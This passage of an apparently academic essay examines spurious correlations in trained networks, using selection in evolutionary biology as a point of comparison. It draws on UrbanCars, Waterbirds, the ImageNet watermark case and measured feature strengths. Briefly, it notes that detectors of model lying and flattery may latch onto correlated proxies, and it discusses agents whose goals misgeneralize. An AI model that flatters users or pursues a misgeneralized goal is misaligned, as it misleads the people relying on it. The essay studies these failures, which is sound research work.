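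A negative result from such an experiment is harder to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar test on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that had to move towards a goal. The test replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a version of the task in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing one layer at a time never changed the chosen action in 456 runs, while replacing every layer always did. Testing only single layers could have suggested that the model ignored the positions. But replacing every layer replaces nearly the whole computation, so it does not show how the model uses them.

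### Measuring the strength of features

Researchers can also use tests on conflict examples to predict which feature a network will learn. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned a small language model to sort passages into two classes, using training sets in which two features always coincided. In one set, all the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. They then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, and found that it had learned to sort by language.

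They repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a strength, much like a chess player's rating:

expected preference for feature A over feature B = strength of A − strength of B

The preference is measured in log-odds and averaged over the two kinds of conflict example. When the researchers left a pair out of the calculation, the strengths predicted its winner 92% of the time. Language was among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and flattery of the user's mistaken beliefs were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn some other feature that correlates with lying in its training data.

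The strengths depend on the training method. When the researchers trained only a linear classifier on the model's internal activity, the ranking was noticeably different. If two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes reversed the result. The strengths therefore describe what a particular kind of training tends to favour, which may have little to do with differences in loss.

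### When a third feature still goes with the intended one

A network can pass every test that separates F from G and still respond to a third feature, H. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual tests mainly confirm that a model avoids certain known shortcuts, and do not show that it uses meaningful features.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* what can happen when a designer deals with only one of two spurious features. In their dataset, UrbanCars, a classifier has to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture also has a background and another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each of these matches the type of car 95% of the time, independently of the other.

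Li and colleagues then trained networks with group DRO, using labels for the background, the object or both. This table shows how many percentage points accuracy dropped on unusual pictures, compared with pictures like those in training:

| Labels used | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
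| object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for the background more than doubled the accuracy drop on images with unusual objects, and correcting for the object doubled the drop on images with unusual backgrounds. Li and colleagues interpret the larger drops as stronger reliance on the shortcut that was left uncorrected.

The small classifier with shape and colour shows another way this can happen. Suppose that it also receives *texture*, a second spurious feature that equals 2y in training, just like colour. The maximum-margin weights are proportional to the strengths of the features, so they are 1/9 for shape and 2/9 each for colour and texture. If the designer decorrelates colour but not texture, they become 0.2, 0 and 0.4:

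| | All three correlated | Colour decorrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Shape weight | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| Colour weight | 0.22 | 0 |
| Texture weight | 0.22 | 0.4 |
| Score when only texture misleads | 0.11 | −0.6 |
| Score when only colour misleads | 0.11 | 1 |
| Score when colour and texture mislead | −0.78 | −0.6 |

A positive score means the classifier gives the right answer. Before the change, it was right when only texture was misleading, because colour and shape together outweighed texture. Afterwards it gets those objects wrong, because colour, which had happened to help, no longer does. The texture and shape weights have grown by the same factor, so the classifier does not favour texture over shape any more than before.

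Alavi proves a general version of this for linear classifiers. Removing one spurious feature can lower accuracy in some groups, but never in the worst group. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern, since the drop when both features were unusual shrank in every case. Deep networks may also come to rely more on the remaining shortcut, but a larger drop on one group isn't enough to show that they do.

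Alavi found the same pattern in photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds and watermarks. Randomizing the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark misled. Randomizing the watermarks too raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Another test used eight artificial spurious features. Randomizing four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42 points on pictures where only features from the other four misled, so the network had not learned to ignore spurious features in general.

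Even a very familiar dataset can contain unknown features of this kind. ImageNet was already the most popular dataset for testing image classifiers when Li and colleagues noticed that many of its pictures of cartons had a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to all the test pictures, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the network often mistook other objects for cartons. Methods that made networks rely less on texture or background usually did not fix this, and some made it worse.

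H can also be a combination of features the designer already knows about. Suppose the training data contain Spanish code, English code and English prose, and the designer wants the network to detect code. The English code rules out the rule "Spanish", but the rule "code or Spanish" still labels all three correctly and fails only on Spanish prose. The researchers who measured feature strength trained a model this way, with one type of conflict example and not the other. The model classified the missing type correctly in 69% of pairs, and it usually failed when the spurious feature was much stronger than the intended one.

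### What further decorrelation can exclude

A designer who suspects H can also add training examples that separate it from F. If responding to H then gives a higher loss than responding to F, training can select for F over H, and new tests can show whether it did. Each of these steps can rule out one rival feature, or a whole family of rivals if the new examples vary many features together.

The designer doesn't always have to remove every spurious feature to get the right answers. In Alavi's model, the maximum-margin classifier gets every conflict example right if the square of the intended feature's strength is greater than the sum of the squared strengths of the remaining spurious features. With shape at 1 and texture at 2, it fails because 1 is less than 4. If there were instead two remaining spurious features with strengths of 0.5, the sum would be 0.5, and the classifier would be right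 even when both pointed to the wrong class. It would still respond to both, so perfect accuracy on conflict examples does not show that the classifier uses only the intended feature.

There are also limits on what anyone can prove from such tests. Alavi derives an upper bound on a network's error from its accuracy on ordinary examples and how often its answer changes after an edit, allowing for mistakes by the model that checks the edits. The bound applies to any kind of network, but only to mixtures of the original examples and the kinds of edit the designer tried. Alavi also shows that two causal explanations can fit the same training data and still disagree about every group of conflict examples. More data of the same kind would not help the designer choose between them.

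Some features can never be separated, because any flat figure with three straight sides must also have three angles, for example, but a network would give the same answers whichever of the two it responded to.

### How far the comparison with biology holds

Andersson's experiment studied selection that was already happening, whereas a designer who adds images of cows on beaches to the training data changes the selection. If the new network responds to cows, that is evidence about what the new data selected for, but not about what the old data did.

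Testing the old network on images of cows on beaches doesn't settle that either, because the test only shows what the network responds to now. Sober accepts a similar limit for experiments on living animals, which test present selection.

Designers can repeat a training run with a different correlation between features, whereas no one can rerun the widowbird's evolution with a different correlation between tail length and health. They can save the starting weights, the data and the order of the examples, then train twice, with and without the conflict examples. Any difference between the resulting networks is due to those examples, apart from small variations in the computer's arithmetic.

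Comparing the network with one trained without conflict examples is useful because a network can respond to F for reasons unrelated to those examples. Once colour was recoded as y/2, the small classifier got new conflict examples right without having trained on any, and a network may have learned to recognize birds from ImageNet before it saw Waterbirds. If the network trained without conflict examples passes the same tests, the designer can't conclude that the conflict examples made the other network pass.

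However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents differed so much from one seed to another that a designer should repeat the comparison with several seeds. Even then, it shows only that the added examples made a difference, not which of their features did. If all the cows on beaches have horns, the designer would need another run with hornless ones.

The comparison with biology also depends on how the designer separates the features. Editing the data creates new combinations of features, much as crossing monkeyflowers creates new combinations of traits. Reweighting keeps the same combinations but changes how much weight success on each one gets, as if pollinators began to visit the rare flowers more often. An invariance penalty also changes how success is measured.

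The difference between editing and reweighting matters most when the data lacks some combinations of features and labels. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 8,000 small pictures with four artificial spurious features, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. All four should mismatch the label in about 0.05⁴ of the pictures, or one in 160,000, so the dataset would usually contain no such picture. Worst-group accuracy was 34.4% with group DRO and 43.6% with last-layer retraining, but 71.3% when Alavi's method edited the pictures to randomize all four features. Reweighting can also create new correlations, as it did between pairs of words in Serrano and colleagues' experiments.

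### What "intended" adds

In natural selection, survival and reproduction determine what counts as success, but the designer of a training run has to choose what counts, usually by choosing labels or rewards. Separating two features in the data lets the loss favour one of them, and the labels determine which. For example, pictures of cows and camels on both grass and sand can train a network to recognize either animals or landscapes. Responding to the animal gives the lower loss if a cow on sand is labelled "cow", and responding to the sand does if the same picture is labelled "desert".

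Calling a feature "spurious" therefore says something about the designer's purposes as well as about the data. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, analysed 65 papers and found that machine learning researchers usually have something else in mind. They found four reasons for objecting to a correlation:

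- *Relevance*: it has nothing to do with the task.
- *Generalizability*: it will not hold in new data.
- *Human-likeness*: a person would not use it for the task.
- *Harmfulness*: using it could hurt people.

In one of their examples, a network that was supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognize the metal markers that technicians place on patients, which differed between hospitals. All four objections apply to this network, but they don't always apply together. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness could predict tides without causing them. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it may generalize well. In online comments, mentions of some minority groups are consistently correlated with abuse. A filter that relied on this might generalize well too, but it would also block harmless comments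 that mention those groups.

Bell and Wang add that no function can generalize to every possible dataset, because for any correlation, some dataset would reverse it. A designer who wants a network to generalize therefore has to specify which data it should generalize to. That choice also determines which third features matter. A network that detects cows by their horns may be good enough for a farm where every cow has horns, but not for one with hornless breeds.

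The designer's intention may also be too vague to settle the question. The agents that followed the yellow gem had trained on a yellow line. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only because they assume the designer wanted lines. If the designer had never thought about red lines or yellow gems, there might be no fact about which one the agent was supposed to reach. More data could separate the two features, but someone would first have to decide which one to reward.

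Selection is still a matter of fact, because each response has a definite loss once the designer has fixed the examples and labels. Whether F is the intended feature is a separate question, and the answer affects training only through the data, the rewards and the objective.

### Whether decorrelation fixes the target

The best argument that decorrelation can fix the target starts with random assignment, which meant that Andersson didn't have to list everything correlated with tail length. A designer can similarly paste randomly chosen animals onto randomly chosen backgrounds. The type of animal is then uncorrelated, on average, with grass, sky, watermarks and anything else in the background, including features that nobody has noticed. The only remaining alternatives to the intended feature are those that come with the animal or with the pasting.

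The remaining rivals also have to be features the network could respond to. As with Neander's frogs, training can't have selected for a response that no network in the run ever had. Most of the strange rules one could invent to fit the data play no part in training, because gradient descent favours simpler rules. If the designer has separated F from all the features the network readily uses, and repeated runs produce networks that respond to F only when the training data includes the conflict examples, then selection for F is by far the best explanation.

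In an idealized case, the conclusion follows mathematically. *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* considers an AI that learns from preferences and values outcomes by a weighted sum of their features. The paper assumes unlimited data, no preferences for the worse outcome, and no perfect correlation between any combination of spurious features and any combination of the features that matter. Under conditions like these, a linear regression of true value on the features has only one best set of weights, which gives every spurious feature a weight of zero. Similarly, in Alavi's linear model, the classifier's decisions depend only on the intended feature if the edits randomize every spurious feature and keep the labels correct.

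The argument that decorrelation only narrows the candidates is that removing every spurious correlation requires a complete list of spurious features, and a training run can't show that the list is complete. Randomizing the backgrounds in pictures of cows doesn't separate cows from their horns, and it doesn't address other differences between the training pictures and the ones the network will meet later. If some feature H still correlates perfectly with the intended feature F, the training data don't distinguish between them.

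Real networks can also compute more than weighted sums. Bell and Wang note that infinitely many functions fit any fixed set of training examples. Some of these functions, like the classifier Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed, behave as intended only on familiar pictures. Even if gradient descent rarely finds such functions, we can't conclude from this that training selected against them.

Tests can miss the same rival features as the training data, because the same people usually design both. In the yellow-line experiment, Langosco and colleagues varied colour and shape, and the agents seemed to follow colour. The role of the colour grids became clear only when Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried lines in other colours. Also training the agents on red lines and yellow gems might have removed the preference for yellow without revealing what they were detecting.

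The second argument seems right about what follows strictly from a successful run. The first is still a good reason for confidence when the designer has randomized broadly, used correct labels and repeated the run with and without the change. How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on where the network will be used. If H and F also occur together there, a network that responds to H will give the same answers as one that responds to F. If they don't, the designer will need to find examples of one without the other before the network encounters them in use.
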